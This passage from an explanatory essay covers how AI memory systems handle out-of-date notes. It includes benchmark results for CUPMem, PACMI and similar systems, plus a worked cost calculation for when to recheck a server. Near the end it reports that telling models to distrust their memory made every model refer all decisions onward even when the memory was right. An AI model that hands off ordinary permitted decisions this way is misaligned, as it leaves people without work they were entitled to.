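| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
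| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best ordinary model, though newer models may do better. When asked directly, it usually said that a fact was out of date, but it often answered as if the fact were current when a user assumed it was. Similarly, an assistant might tell someone who asks on Thursday that Monday's server inspection is old, then accept the premise when a colleague writes "since the server is sound, find the bug in the test".

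The scoring treats an old belief as either valid or invalid, which is too simple for some scenarios. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion into a boot, and the answer scored as correct is that the user no longer lives in Portland. The scorpion is evidence of a move, but the user might be on holiday, so a careful assistant would lower its credence that the user still lives in Portland and perhaps ask.

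CUPMem, the prototype in the last row, does most of its processing when new information arrives. It searches for old entries that the information might affect, including entries on other subjects, then keeps each one, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the matter as unknown. It answers questions from the entries that are still active. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary tasks.

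### Having the newer note and using the older one

A model may not use the right note even when a search finds it. In *STALE*, the memory system LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact. Even when it retrieved that evidence, it failed 99% of the time.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of the older note. They used a benchmark of numbered statements and told the models that a later statement replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. For each of 74 questions, a model first saw the newest statement on the subject and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the obsolete answer.

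The design is good because the amount of text hardly changes, but the statements' age may not fully explain the results. The obsolete statements often match what models learned in training, and the newer ones are invented. In one case, the older statement gives Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and the newer one gives Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that their results can't separate the effect of a statement's age from that of its familiarity. Both models are also fairly small.

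An obvious remedy is to let ordinary code pick the newest note. Reddy and Challaram (2026) proposed this for the same benchmark in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. A language model lists every statement that answers the question, and a line of code takes the one with the highest number. Accuracy was 10.8 points higher than when the model answered directly. After separating the two steps, they revised the paper and renamed it *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, which reports that the code was only 2 points better than a model choosing from the same kind of list, and no better with the longest histories. Most of the gain came from making the list first. On 45 questions from a more realistic benchmark, the method showed no advantage, with 26 correct answers against 29 for the direct approach.

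This suggests that an assistant with several notes about the server should list them all with their dates before drawing a conclusion. Choosing the newest is not always right. If Monday's note records a full inspection and Tuesday's records a guess, the assistant should combine them and give Monday's more weight. If two reports conflict and neither is clearly better, it can keep both. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that kept both reports until a later check settled the matter, and then answered correctly 97.9% of the time. A system that stored raw reports usually detected the conflict but answered correctly only 57.1% of the time after the check.

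### Retiring a note without deleting it

If one note is out of date, others that depend on it may be too. Monday's inspection supports the claim that a failed test is probably a false alarm, and that claim may have led to a decision not to call an engineer. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores these links and uses them to update the status of records when new evidence arrives. It marks the replaced record "superseded", a claim that rests on it "needs verification", and a past decision based on that claim "historical only". Unaffected records stay "active". *PACMI* also checks whether a question relies on a superseded fact, and alerts the model if it does.

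Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases, each with one question about the present, one about the past, and one that contained an outdated assumption. PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, and the whole gap came from the questions with an outdated assumption. Without the check for such assumptions, PACMI's accuracy fell to 83%. Without the step that follows links to dependent records, errors rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.057).

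The test was easy in some respects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the links by hand, that every case had the same simple structure, and that there were only six old records to search. Their clearest practical result is that a system which rewrote old records in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past. An assistant should therefore mark Monday's note as old and keep its text. The inspection remains the best evidence about Monday, and the assistant needs it to work out when the server broke.

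CUPMem and PACMI both change a record's status when new evidence arrives. After three days without any, both would leave "2% chance of a fault" active, even though the server could have broken without sending anyone a message. In the system *FadeMem* (2026) describes, memories fade with time, and an older one weakens further when a newer one contradicts it. But a memory's strength isn't the chance that it is still true, so the assistant has to adjust each noted credence itself for the time that has passed, at a rate that suits its subject.

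### Keep, discount or check again

An assistant that finds a note relevant to a decision can go through these steps.

1. Work out which dated claim the note supports. If the date is missing, average over the possible dates.
2. Find out which evidence the note already includes.
3. Move the credence forward to today, at the rate at which the matter changes.
4. Add any new evidence once.
5. Compare the cost of a fresh check with the cost of being wrong.

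The assistant can keep the belief in its notes if the third step would change it too little to affect the decision. This is usually the case after three days with a server that breaks one day in a thousand.

As before, suppose an engineer costs $70 and saves $100 if the server is broken, so calling one is worthwhile when the credence p that it is broken is above 0.7. Suppose also that an inspection would show whether the server is broken. When p is below 0.7, the assistant would otherwise do nothing, so an inspection is worth $30 × p because it may find a fault worth fixing. When p is above 0.7, the assistant would otherwise call the engineer, so an inspection is worth $70 × (1 − p) because it may save an unnecessary visit. The assistant should inspect if this value exceeds the price of the inspection.

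The table shows what happens after Thursday's failed test if an inspection costs $10. The last column uses the correct credence of 0.754.

| How the assistant treats Monday's note | Its credence | What it thinks an inspection is worth | What it does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it as though it were fresh | 0.155 | $5 | Nothing | $0 |
| Discounts it for three days | 0.754 | $17 | Inspects | $12.60 |
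| Ignores it | 0.900 | $7 | Calls the engineer | $5.40 |
| Discounts it but counts the failure twice | 0.965 | $2 | Calls the engineer | $5.40 |

Only the assistant that discounts the note correctly recognizes that it is uncertain enough to justify looking again. Counting the failure twice is harmful mainly because it makes a $10 inspection seem pointless.

The same calculation gives a time for rechecking when no test has failed. The inspection is then worth more than $10 once the chance of a fault exceeds one third, which happens on the fifth day after Monday. If the server changed only one day in a thousand, it would take about 530 days. A higher cost of error has the opposite effect. If calling the engineer to a broken server saved $1,000, an inspection would be worth about $62 on Tuesday. (These figures count only the benefit on the day itself, and an inspection is also useful for several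 days afterwards.)

Checking an assistant's notes works better than telling it to be suspicious of them. In the experiments with Alice's access rights, Kwon found that labelling a memory "unverified" worked on some models and not others. An instruction to distrust the memory made every model refer every decision to someone else, even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also look Alice up in an official directory, they made no wrong grants and didn't need to refer any decisions. Real directories aren't always right, as the one in that experiment was, but looking someone up takes almost no effort and a wrong grant may do a lot of damage. For the server, the equivalent is to run the $10 inspection and record the result with its date, so that the next session has a recent note.
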